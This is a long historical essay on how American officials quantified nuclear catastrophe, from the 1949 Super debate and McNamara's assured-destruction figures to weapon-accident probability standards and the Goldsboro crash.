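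Meanwhile the commissioners had begun to worry that hydrogen bombs, which were much larger, could be dangerous in much smaller numbers. In November 1949 they sent Truman a memorandum on the weapon, which officials called the Super, with a letter from their chairman (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). They told him that "perhaps ten" such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, and that they hoped to have a tentative answer soon.

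Their figure is closer to Reines's than it first appears. The memorandum estimated that one Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, so ten of the largest would equal about 10,000 Hiroshima bombs. Reines needed some 30 to 50 times more in his surface case, but his estimate was uncertain by a factor of 20, and air can be dangerously polluted at levels far below those that would kill everyone. Atmospheric tests later provided a rough check. By 1980, governments had exploded more than 400 megatons above ground over 35 years, exceeding the combined energy of ten of the largest Supers. The tests spread strontium-90 around the world and probably caused additional cancers, but they did not come close to delivering a lethal dose worldwide.

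### The case against the Super

The Soviet test of August 1949 led the commissioners to ask the General Advisory Committee (1949), nine scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build the Super. Eight of the nine met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, and none endorsed the effort.

The members still urged the commission to consider producing more bomb material, and they wanted more atomic weapons for battlefield use. They objected to one technical feature of the Super, its lack of a limit on explosive power. Engineers can bring together only so much uranium or plutonium before a fission bomb becomes unmanageable, but once they have a design that ignites deuterium, they can make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium, which is cheap. An aircraft's capacity would limit the size of a bomb it carried, but a ship could carry a device with no technical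 limit on the damage.

The committee gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years. It estimated that the bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and devastate 20 to 100 times the area. Area grows more slowly because the radius of blast damage rises roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area rises with the square of that cube root:

area ratio = (energy ratio)^(2/3)

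A thousandfold increase in a bomb's energy increases the area it destroys only a hundredfold. Several smaller bombs therefore destroy more ground than one large bomb of the same total energy. This was one reason the commissioners doubted that building Supers would greatly enlarge the area American bombs could destroy by 1956.

For the majority, Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wrote that the Super was "in a totally different category from an atomic bomb". They warned that using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, that a few very large ones might spread radioactivity around the world, and that it "might become a weapon of genocide". They wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately that such a weapon went beyond any military objective and entered "the range of very great natural catastrophes".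 They called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to renounce it only if other nations pledged to do the same. They thought a pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States would probably detect another country's test.

The majority wrote that if the Soviet Union used a Super, retaliation with America's large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". But if enough atomic bombs could do as much to an enemy, the Super was less different in kind than they claimed. Their best reply would have been that the Super's explosive power had no upper limit and that it endangered people outside the war. That reply makes the fear of worldwide contamination central to their case, and they had the least evidence for that part.

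### Truman's decision and NSC-68

The five commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised Truman against developing the Super at that time. Smyth, a physicist, added that a decision against development would be easier to reverse than a decision for it. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to use the possibility of the weapon to reopen talks with Moscow in secret, and to build it if the talks failed and the military agreed. Dean argued that renouncing it could give the Soviet Union a monopoly, and that Soviet leaders might hesitate to start a war if one American bomb could destroy Moscow.

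Strauss also wrote to Truman, arguing that the United States should not give up any weapon an enemy could reasonably be expected to have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the Super if the United States did not. They rejected the moral distinction between weapons, arguing that the immorality lay in war itself. Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea since 1942, campaigned for the project. Early in 1950 he wrote that scientists should find out what nature allows and let elected leaders decide whether to build or use the weapon.

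These arguments depended on whether the Soviet Union would build the Super anyway. The majority of the Advisory Committee thought it uncertain that the Russians would succeed within a decade, while the commissioners thought they could probably build it about as quickly as the Americans. The commissioners were closer, as Soviet physicists had started work on a hydrogen bomb by 1948 and tested a full-scale one in November 1955, three years after the first American test. American restraint would not have prevented that research, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented a test. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York argued that the United States could safely have waited, because its fission bombs would have deterred an attack while it caught up.

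On 31 January 1950 Truman met his advisers for a few minutes and asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. When told that they could, he said there was no choice, and he announced his decision to go ahead that day. The Federation of American Scientists objected that no weapon could bring security and pointed out that no city in the world was a better target than New York. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy and had pushed for the project, appealed for a spectacular new effort to avert atomic war. The previous autumn he had asked his staff to study the hydrogen bomb in relation to international control (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1950).

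Truman also ordered a review of national strategy. A group led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, delivered it in April 1950 as NSC-68. The group held that the main danger was Soviet power and the Soviet rulers' aim of dominating the world. It argued that nuclear weapons made that power more dangerous, but that abolishing them would leave the Soviet Union with its larger army. It also saw no prospect of effective international control until the Soviet system changed. The group recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied forces of every kind, including hydrogen bombs if these proved feasible. Truman approved the policy that September, after the Korean War had begun.

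Nitze's group feared the loss of free institutions as well as death and destruction, and it counted Soviet domination as a catastrophe even without a war. Compton, by contrast, had thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind, by Buck's account. The group also set a threshold of 100 atomic bombs on target, which it judged would seriously damage the United States. It estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by the middle of 1954 and that about half would reach their targets. The calculation did not include the contamination that had alarmed Oppenheimer's committee six months earlier.

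## 1950 to 1980: nuclear war measured in deaths and destroyed industry

Nitze's group had measured danger by the number of bombs that would hit their targets. Over the next decade, officials learned to convert that number into estimates of deaths and the share of industry destroyed. At first they used these estimates to judge which side would come out ahead in a nuclear war. By the mid-1960s Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was using them to argue about how many missiles to buy.

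### How a model turned weapons into deaths

To estimate deaths, an analyst started with a scenario that set who struck first, how much warning the other side had and which forces were ready. The analyst assigned weapons to targets such as airfields, missile sites and city centres, then subtracted those expected to break down or be destroyed by the enemy before they arrived. For each remaining weapon, the analyst used standard formulas to calculate the strength of the blast at different distances, drew circles of equal blast strength on a population map and applied a death rate to the people inside each one. Analysts calculated fallout deaths separately, using typical winds and a guess at how many people would find shelter.

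If a one-megaton warhead kills as many people as live in 40 square miles, it kills 600,000 in the middle of a large city with 15,000 people per square mile, and 120,000 in a smaller city with 3,000 per square mile. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible targets the densest places first, so each further warhead kills fewer people than the one before. Much of the 1960s argument about nuclear war depended on that decline.

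War planners, by contrast, wanted a high probability of destroying particular targets. If one warhead has a 70 per cent chance of wrecking a bomber base, two have a 91 per cent chance and three about 97 per cent. The American war plan of the early 1960s, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), called for a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to most targets. The guidance in force in 1964 raised this to 95 per cent for the most urgent nuclear targets, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group at George Washington University. To reach these odds, planners assigned several weapons to a single target, a practice that critics called overkill. They also based their damage estimates on blast and ignored fire and smoke.

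### The net evaluations

In 1955 the National Security Council set up a secret Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which estimated each year what a nuclear war would do to both sides. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) traces its findings. In 1954 a forerunner had estimated that a high-altitude Soviet bomber attack would kill 9.6 million people in industrial areas if nobody left the cities. In 1957 the subcommittee estimated 46 million American deaths if air defences were on alert and 85 million in a worse case. Larger bombs and fallout probably explain most of the increase.

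| Report | War described | American deaths | Deaths on the other side | Subcommittee's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Soviet attack in 1961 | 50 million | 196 million in the Soviet bloc and China | The balance of strength would favour the United States |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962, with American forces on alert | 60 million within a year | 96 million in the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union would suffer more |
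| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in 1963 | 48 to 71 million | 67 million in the Soviet Union, 76 million in China | Destruction almost beyond assessment |
| 1963 | Soviet first strikes, 1964 to 1968 | 93 to 134 million | About 140 million in the Soviet Union | Neither side could avoid very severe damage |

For the 1958 report, President Eisenhower asked the staff to study an American attack on cities as well as military bases. The staff included every city of more than 25,000 people and assigned 100 megatons to Moscow. Eisenhower thought the resulting destruction was about right, but opposed going further because there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. Gerard Smith, a State Department official, questioned whether the attack was moral and whether it destroyed more than necessary.

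Eisenhower then ordered a study of which targets would best deter a war. General Thomas Hickey and his staff recommended a mixture of military and urban targets that would cause casualties among more than 35 per cent of the Soviet population and 15 per cent of the Chinese. They expected the United States to "prevail" after such an attack. Official policy defined prevailing as surviving as a nation while the enemy lost the will and ability to fight, so a war that killed 50 million Americans could count as a success. Hickey's staff doubted that the United States would still prevail once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles, but their recommendation shaped the first SIOP.

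President Kennedy heard his first net evaluation in July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The subcommittee wrote that the damage to political, military and economic life would be so vast as to "practically defy accurate assessment". Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, recalled that Kennedy said to him, "And we call ourselves the human race." The remark probably followed this briefing.

### Herman Kahn's postwar states

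While the net evaluations stayed secret, Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, published similar calculations in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He disputed the common assumption that all large nuclear wars would end in much the same way, and gave a table of what he called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states."

| Americans killed | Years for the economy to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
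| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn set no single level at which a war became a catastrophe. A planner who accepts his table has a reason to pay for shelters, or for missiles that can destroy enemy missiles, if they would reduce deaths from 40 million to 20 million. He argued that the United States could lose its fifty or so largest metropolitan areas and rebuild them from the rest of the country. He also reported asking Americans how many American deaths they would accept to defend Europe. After some discussion, most gave a number between 10 and 60 million, usually near the top of that range.

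The mathematician James Newman, reviewing Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) in *Scientific American*, called it a moral tract on mass murder. Critics feared that leaders who believed a country could recover from nuclear war would be more willing to risk one. Kahn answered in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) that refusing to study such a war would not prevent it, and that a president in a crisis would need to have considered the choices beforehand. Officials had already been comparing outcomes with tens of millions dead for several years before his 1960 book appeared.

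The recovery column is harder to defend. Kahn had no example of a country that had lost half its people and most of its industry in a day. A recovery time of 50 or 100 years also assumes that enough government, trade and farming would survive for recovery to begin. The 1961 net evaluation, written with access to secret estimates, expressed doubt that anyone could assess such a collapse.

### Trying to limit the damage

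McNamara at first believed, much as Kahn did, that some nuclear wars would be much less terrible than others and that strategy could affect which kind occurred. This approach became known as damage limitation. It meant reducing the harm to one's own country by destroying enemy weapons before launch, intercepting those already on their way, and sheltering the population. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) gave the approach some support. The figures below are millions of deaths from a first strike without warning.

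| Attacker's targets | Americans killed by a Soviet strike | West Europeans killed by a Soviet strike | Soviet citizens killed by an American strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military sites and cities | 75 | 115 | 70 |
| Military sites only, bombs bursting at ground level | 56 | 85 | 55 |
| Military sites only, bombs bursting in the air over unprotected targets | 25 | 15 | 25 |

Estimates of West European deaths varied by 100 million, depending on the attacker's choice of targets and height of burst. A bomb that explodes high in the air causes little local fallout, and one aimed at an airfield may miss most of the nearest city. The estimates also depended on shelter. McNamara's staff assumed that about 80 per cent of Americans and Soviet citizens would improvise protection from fallout. Without that protection, casualties would increase by 50 to 80 per cent, raising American deaths from 75 million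 to between 112 and 135 million.

The low figures depended on both governments sparing cities while destroying each other's nuclear forces. If the United States struck first and the Soviet Union responded by firing everything it had left at American cities, the same staff estimated 62 million American deaths. In June 1962 McNamara nevertheless proposed in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, that nuclear war be fought much like earlier wars, against military forces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), the speech alarmed the public and encouraged Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, to ask for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, recalled him repeatedly asking where the ceiling was. The strategy set no limit on the number of American missiles, because each new Soviet missile added a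 target.

The 1963 net evaluation tested damage limitation more thoroughly. The subcommittee's director, General Leon Johnson of the Air Force, had his staff simulate both a Soviet and a U.S. first strike for each year from 1964 to 1968. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) used deaths as the "primary yardstick". If the Soviet Union struck first in 1964, 409 of its weapons would reach the United States and kill 93 million people. If the United States struck first, 108 would still arrive and kill 63 million.

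In the simulation, an American first strike reduced the Soviet attack by about three-quarters but deaths by only a third. This was partly because the Soviet planners aimed their remaining weapons at cities. Much of the rest of the difference arose because deaths per warhead decline as an attack grows, so a small force aimed at the largest cities can kill a large share of the people that a large force could.

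Johnson's staff then assumed that in 1968 the United States would also have enough missiles to destroy nearly all the Soviet launchers whose positions were known, missile defences around 23 cities, and blast shelters for 34 million people. The Soviet Union could still deliver 106 weapons and kill 51 million Americans. An attacker could also get around missile defences by exploding very large bombs outside the defended area and letting the wind carry fallout into the city. Johnson's staff estimated that 136 ten-megaton bombs used this way would kill 47 million people in the 23 cities, though fallout shelters would save 30 million of them.

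On 12 September 1963 Johnson told Kennedy, "There is no way, no matter what we do, to avoid unacceptable damage", but he did not define "unacceptable". His staff wrote that the weapons then planned could not by themselves reduce casualties to "an acceptable level", and they gave no figure either. The finding does not depend much on the exact threshold, since more than 50 million Americans died in every case they simulated.

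Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate". The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a guide to its published records, describes a consensus at the highest level that an American pre-emptive strike would be futile. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had already said that planners who expected to win by killing 100 million Russians while losing 30 million Americans were "living in a total dreamland". He and Kennedy judged the catastrophe by what the United States would lose. As recently as 1962, the subcommittee had found that the net balance would favour the United States. The war plan still kept its pre-emptive options.

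The subcommittee produced no more annual reports of this kind, and by early 1965 McNamara had persuaded President Lyndon Johnson to abolish it. McNamara argued that other offices did the work better. James Goodby, who had served on the subcommittee's staff, thought McNamara saw it as a rival channel to the White House. Abolishing it left the president with one fewer source of estimates independent of McNamara's analysts.

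### Assured destruction in figures

If the United States could neither win a nuclear war nor make one tolerable, McNamara still had to say how much retaliation would prevent one. In his September 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he defined assured destruction as the ability to inflict "unacceptable damage" on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise attack. The aggressor's society would be "no longer viable in twentieth-century terms". Missiles in submarines and underground silos mattered so much because they were likely to survive the first strike.

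McNamara's figures changed several times. In late 1963 he proposed destroying the Soviet government and military controls, 30 per cent of the population, half of industrial capacity and 150 cities. Kermit Gordon, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, put the deaths at 68 million in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*. In 1964 McNamara wrote that killing 25 per cent of the population, or 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of industry would end the Soviet Union as a national society, as Payne (2023) notes in *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting*. According to the arms control historian Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), McNamara initially set the standard at 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry, and later lowered it to 20 to 25 per cent and half.

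The difference between 30 and 20 per cent was more than 20 million lives. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, described the final figures as a "judgment" by McNamara that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes the passage.

McNamara also told the president in 1963 that the calculation was a way to judge whether the United States had enough weapons, not a description of how it would aim them. The actual war plan had five main options, and only one combined military targets with cities and industry. The 1964 guidance included urban and industrial targets, and the Joint Staff, the officers serving the Joint Chiefs, suggested using population loss as the main measure of success against an enemy society. That makes it hard to accept the stronger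 claim that General Russell Dougherty, who later commanded Strategic Air Command, made to Air & Space Forces Magazine: "We never targeted cities."

### Why 400 megatons

Enthoven and Smith's book contains the calculation that shaped the standard, showing what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to a Soviet population of about 247 million. McNamara used the same figures in his statements to Congress. The last column here divides added deaths by added warheads.

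| One-megaton warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Added deaths per further 100 warheads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 37 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 15 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 11 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 5.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | about 3 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | about 2 |

Soviet industry was concentrated in a limited number of cities, so the first few hundred warheads would destroy nearly all the industry that any larger force could. Doubling the force from 400 to 800 warheads would destroy only one more percentage point of Soviet industry. Deaths would level off less sharply, and increasing the force from 400 warheads to 1,600 would kill another 42 million people. But each additional 100 warheads would kill fewer people than the last, while the price of a warhead stayed roughly the same, and McNamara's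 analysts considered the added damage beyond 400 too small to justify the cost.

The table also shows that the requirement to destroy half of industry was easy to meet, because any force that killed a fifth of the population would already have destroyed about 70 per cent of industry. About 200 delivered warheads were enough to meet the lower end of McNamara's final standard. His staff planned for far more because they wanted bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles each to be able to deliver 400 megatons on their own.

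McNamara looked for diminishing returns before he adopted assured destruction. In the autumn of 1961 Major William Smith, an aide to Kennedy's military adviser, described the method in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor*. McNamara compared his own proposed forces with the largest that the armed services wanted, and found that the extra weapons would destroy very little more. By 1963 the Pentagon was using "assured destruction" to justify 1,200 Minuteman missiles. Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy, criticised the argument in the State Department's *Comment on DOD Memorandum*, and suspected that Enthoven would respond with a new rationale for the same figures.

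Gordon then used the Pentagon's own test to argue that there was little case for missiles beyond the 950 already approved, and that stopping there would save $571 million. McNamara ended up with 1,000, while the Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. According to Krepon, Bundy later wrote that Congress would find 1,000 acceptably large, and that McNamara could not have shown that number to be strategically necessary.

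In this way a budget limit became a definition of catastrophe. The calculation showed the point at which further spending would do little more damage to Soviet cities. McNamara called the damage near that point "unacceptable", as if the calculation had also shown what would deter Soviet leaders. How much damage they would refuse to risk depended on what they valued and how desperate they were. The calculation included neither, so the curve would have had the same shape if they had cared nothing for their cities.

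According to the National Security Archive, the Joint Staff reported in 1964 that killing 30 per cent of the Chinese population, or 212 million people, would take an "exorbitant" effort because 84 per cent of the population lived in the countryside. They proposed instead to destroy 30 cities and half of industrial floor space, with 30 per cent urban deaths, and concluded that China would then no longer be a viable nation. If they meant 30 per cent of all city dwellers, about 34 million people would die, or 5 per cent of the population. On that reading, the planners had lowered the share of deaths they thought would end a society from 30 per cent to about 5 because the higher figure was too hard to reach.

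### Critics and defenders of the number

Kaufmann, who had helped develop the standard, called it "a white lie" in 1996 and said its main purpose was to fend off the Air Force. He said this three decades later, but Kaysen's suspicion in 1963 supports his account. Kaufmann's admission does not show that the standard would have failed, because a number chosen for budgetary reasons might still be adequate for deterrence.

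Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute attacked assured destruction on moral grounds. In 1969 he added "mutual" to the name, producing the acronym MAD, for a condition in which each side could destroy the other's society. He thought governments might have to live with this condition for a time, but should look for a way out and should not deliberately build a system whose failure would exterminate millions of civilians. Some writers have since adapted the idea of MAD to rivalry over advanced AI.

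Three years later Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972) asked in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* whether Soviet leaders thought in the same terms, and found no similar concept in published Soviet military writing. If Moscow had wanted an assured ability to destroy American cities, it should have objected to American defences around them. Yet Soviet officials treated the first American plan to defend cities against missiles as prudent, and became hostile only after Washington changed it to protect missile silos. This evidence is thin because, as Boylan and colleagues conceded, most Soviet criticism was aimed at the American arms industry and its influence. Two months after their paper, the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, which left both countries' cities exposed. Its leaders may have accepted mutual vulnerability by then, or may simply have wanted to stop an American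 lead in the technology.

Boylan and colleagues also quoted Harold Brown, a physicist and former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1969 that Soviet leaders might accept heavy losses if they expected the United States to cease to exist while their own country recovered. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people, roughly one in seven, in the Second World War and had emerged as a superpower. Those deaths were spread over four years, and allies sent supplies, so the war is a poor guide to the effects of losing a fifth of the population in a day. Still, the Soviet recovery is a reason to think American estimates of what Soviet leaders could not bear might be wrong.

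Presidents also objected that the standard could leave them too few choices in a nuclear war. In 1970 Richard Nixon asked whether a president under attack should have no choice but to order the mass killing of enemy civilians, knowing that the mass killing of Americans would follow. His administration added more limited options in 1974. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, carried this further with a "countervailing strategy", which Carter approved in Presidential Directive 59 on 25 July 1980. American forces would threaten what Soviet leaders seemed to value most: their political and military control, their armed forces, and the industry that would supply a war. Brown kept the ability to destroy cities but said its use "must not be automatic".

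Brown now defined unacceptable damage by what the enemy valued, which makes better sense as a theory of deterrence. But civilians would still have died in enormous numbers. The Pentagon estimated in 1962 that ground bursts on military sites alone would kill 55 million Soviet citizens, the same number McNamara named in 1964 as enough to end the Soviet Union as a national society. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads would have reduced that toll by 1980, though the number of military targets had also grown. The countervailing strategy also had no obvious upper limit on forces, the same problem that had led McNamara to abandon his Ann Arbor proposal.

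Defenders of assured destruction valued it because it limited how many weapons a country needed. Kaysen, who had doubted the case for 1,200 missiles, argued in 1968 that neither superpower could hope for more than a secure ability to retaliate. More weapons would only make the balance more expensive, and war more destructive if deterrence failed. A government confident that it could retaliate could also wait to see what its rival built instead of reacting to every forecast.

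A standard based on cities is also easier to check, as Leitenberg (1985) explains in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*. Cities do not move, so an analyst can calculate how many warheads would destroy them, and members of Congress can follow the calculation. The ability to destroy enemy weapons depends on accuracy, warning and who fires first, and a country can lose it when the other side strengthens its silos. Payne objects that advocates of targeting cities, then and now, prefer it because it justifies a smaller force, and that a government should first ask what would deter its opponent.

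The disagreement is about how cautious nuclear-armed leaders are. Bundy wrote in 1969 that any real political leader, American or Soviet, would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of his own cities as a catastrophic blunder, and ten on ten cities as "a disaster beyond history". If he was right, McNamara's percentages were far higher than deterrence required, and it hardly mattered whether the figure was 20 or 30 per cent. Brown worried about a leader in a desperate crisis who would accept the losses to come out ahead. The absence of a nuclear war is consistent with both views, since we cannot tell from it how much less destruction would have deterred one.

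## 1957 to today: how unlikely a nuclear accident has to be

McNamara's analysts calculated what American weapons would do if a president ordered their use. Other officials and engineers worried that a weapon might explode without an order. They could do little about the damage, since an accidental explosion could be as powerful as a deliberate one, so they concentrated on how likely it was. Planners set limits on the probability of such an accident, some as strict as one in a billion.

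The question became urgent with the "sealed-pit" weapons that appeared around 1956, which kept the nuclear material inside the casing all the time. With earlier bombs, crews usually kept the nuclear core apart from the rest until shortly before use, so a fire or crash could set off the ordinary explosive without causing a nuclear explosion. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how the armed forces were also spreading weapons overseas and keeping more of them ready for use. Stevens had spent three decades at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons.

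### Odds taken from floods and tornadoes

In 1955 an Army office studied the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years. Its analysts matched each one to the size of nuclear explosion that would have killed as many people or destroyed as much property, and worked out how often disasters of each size occurred. They reasoned that since the country had survived those disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate, but for peacetime they allowed only about a tenth of that rate. They worked from historical records, whereas Compton, in Pearl Buck's account, had given no basis for his limit of three in a million.

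Their figures survive in the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957). The last column of the table converts each rate into an average interval between accidents.

| Size of accidental explosion | Acceptable number per year in peacetime | One every |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
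| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 0.0003 | 3,300 years |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years |

Together these rates allow about a 6 per cent chance of an accidental nuclear explosion each year, and about 45 per cent over ten years. Most of that risk comes from the smallest weapons, and the 1957 study considered the limit for those too loose. It also questioned the comparison with natural disasters. People treat an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, it said, whereas after a nuclear accident they would probably blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists. A count of deaths and damaged property leaves out this blame, as well as the risk that an enemy might attack in the confusion or that American commanders might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate.

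Engineers needed a figure for a single weapon, so the author multiplied the acceptable yearly rate by a weapon's years in service and divided by the number of weapons. If the country kept 1,000 of the largest bombs for ten years, each could have a one in 10 million chance of exploding by accident over that time (0.00001 × 10 ÷ 1,000). The 1,000 is invented, because censors removed the real figures. He recommended one in 10 million as the design goal for every weapon, covering all causes, including faulty parts, human error and sabotage. He guessed that faulty parts would cause about a tenth as many accidents as people would, so he gave designers a limit of one in 100 million for parts alone.

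He was prepared to relax the goal if it made a weapon militarily unusable. For a large weapon loaded on an aircraft or waiting on a launcher, he would accept a chance of one in 50,000. With 1,000 such weapons, the chance that one would explode by accident during their service is about one in fifty. His superiors did not endorse any of this and published the study only to stimulate ideas.

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, reconstructed the calculations in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. He assumed that the Army set its limits so that accidental explosions would kill as many Americans each year as natural disasters did, about 500. A limit of one in 100,000 for the largest bombs would then imply that one accident kills 50 million people, which he called ridiculously high. The figure is so high partly because the peacetime limits were only a tenth of the natural rate,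 which lowers the implied toll to 5 million. The Army had also matched disasters by size, so the total number of deaths is a poor guide to any one row of the table.

Hellman does not endorse the method, but he applies it to deterrence as a whole. If an all-out nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans, then by the Army's reasoning, one such war every 200,000 years would be acceptable. When he asks people how long deterrence will last, most choose 100 years over 10 or 1,000.

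### Iklé's locks and sensors

Random faults and natural disasters are little help in estimating whether someone will deliberately set off a bomb without orders. Fred Iklé, a social scientist at RAND, considered that danger alongside accidents in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958). He proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that would prevent a warhead from firing until they detected the conditions of an authorized launch or drop, such as the acceleration of a missile.

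Sandia's engineers fitted sensors to existing weapons between 1959 and 1961. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for land-based nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Neither measure required anyone to estimate how many officers might try to fire a weapon without permission. Stevens later commissioned a group to work out an acceptable risk of scattering plutonium, but the group stopped work because deliberate unauthorized acts were so hard to handle.

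### Walske's two standards

By the late 1960s a typical military requirement limited the chance of a premature detonation from faulty parts to one in a million, without specifying whether this applied to each weapon, each year or the whole stockpile. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw that if the figure applied to each of 10,000 weapons, the national risk would be one in 100. Stevens writes that nobody in authority would have accepted that risk.

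Sandia's designers explained that they had meant one in a million for each weapon in each accident. Walske therefore set separate limits for ordinary conditions and accidents in a letter of 14 March 1968. In normal storage and handling before launch, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation could not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it could not exceed one in a million for each exposure or accident. After launch, until the final arming signal, he allowed a chance of one in 10,000.

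Multiplying one in a billion by 10,000 weapons gives one in 100,000, which Stevens calls probably acceptable. The Army had allowed the same odds for its largest bombs, but its limit was for a single year, while Walske's covered the stockpile's whole lifetime. Walske also wrote that his standards were not expected to add time or cost to weapon development. His letter seems mainly to have put in writing what designers already believed they were achieving.

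The standards cover only malfunctions of the warhead's own components. They leave out human error, which the 1957 author had considered the larger danger, as well as sabotage and unauthorized use.

A separate rule, called "one-point safety," covers the explosive around the core. A full nuclear explosion requires this explosive to detonate at several points almost simultaneously, so that it squeezes the core evenly. An impact or a fire is more likely to set it off at one point. If that happens, the rule requires the chance of a nuclear yield above about two kilograms of TNT to be at most one in a million. The standard was difficult to meet at first, and a 1957 safety test called Pascal-A yielded 55 tons, according to Citizendium's *One-point safe criterion*.

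A weapon can satisfy this rule and still spread plutonium. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Sandia National Laboratories (2011) reported that neither crash caused even a partial nuclear detonation, but both caused significant radioactive contamination.

### From one weapon to a stockpile

Suppose a country keeps 10,000 weapons for 25 years and every one meets Walske's limits exactly. In normal conditions, the chance that one of them explodes in a given year is 10,000 ÷ (25 × 1 billion), or one in 2.5 million. If one weapon is also in an accident each year, that adds one in a million. The combined risk is about one in 700,000 a year, and most of it comes from the accident.

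This arithmetic depends on the one-in-a-billion figure being right. Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* explains that the Department of Energy requires several safety subsystems, each largely independent of the others. Designers in effect assume that each subsystem fails one time in 1,000 and multiply the failure rates, so they credit two subsystems with a safety level of one in a million and three with one in a billion.

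The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. A mistake in a wiring diagram, for example, might disable all three. The next table shows what happens if a small fraction of the first subsystem's failures have a shared cause.

| Failures of the first subsystem that also disable the other two | Chance per weapon over 25 years | Chance per year for 10,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|
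| None | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 250 |

In the bottom row, the yearly risk is 10,000 times higher, although each subsystem is as reliable as before. Engineers who tested the subsystems separately might find nothing wrong.

Stevens came to distrust such calculations. Around 1970 he saw military contractors produce tiny estimates that he considered unsupportable, and he agreed with a colleague at Sandia's California branch not to assign probabilities in their own safety analyses. He looked instead for designs that would keep a weapon safe for physical reasons. Older safety switches responded to a 28-volt current, which damaged aircraft wiring might supply. The new "strong links" opened only when they received a distinctive pattern of signals that a short circuit was very unlikely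 to imitate. Designers paired them with "weak links", parts that would fail in a fire before the strong links did and leave the weapon unable to detonate. American laboratories still cite the one-in-a-billion figure, but they support it mainly with these design principles, because nobody could test a billion weapons.

### Goldsboro and the Drell panel

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Common Dreams' *More We Learn About Nuclear Past More Accident Seems Likely* (2014) reports that only one of the four safety mechanisms worked. The breakup pulled out one bomb's arming pins much as a normal release would have. The bomb then descended by parachute, and its sensors detected a real fall. A low-voltage switch that the crew had left in the safe position prevented the explosion. In 1963 McNamara said that chance, "literally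 the failure of two wires to cross", had prevented a nuclear explosion in this crash and another in Texas.

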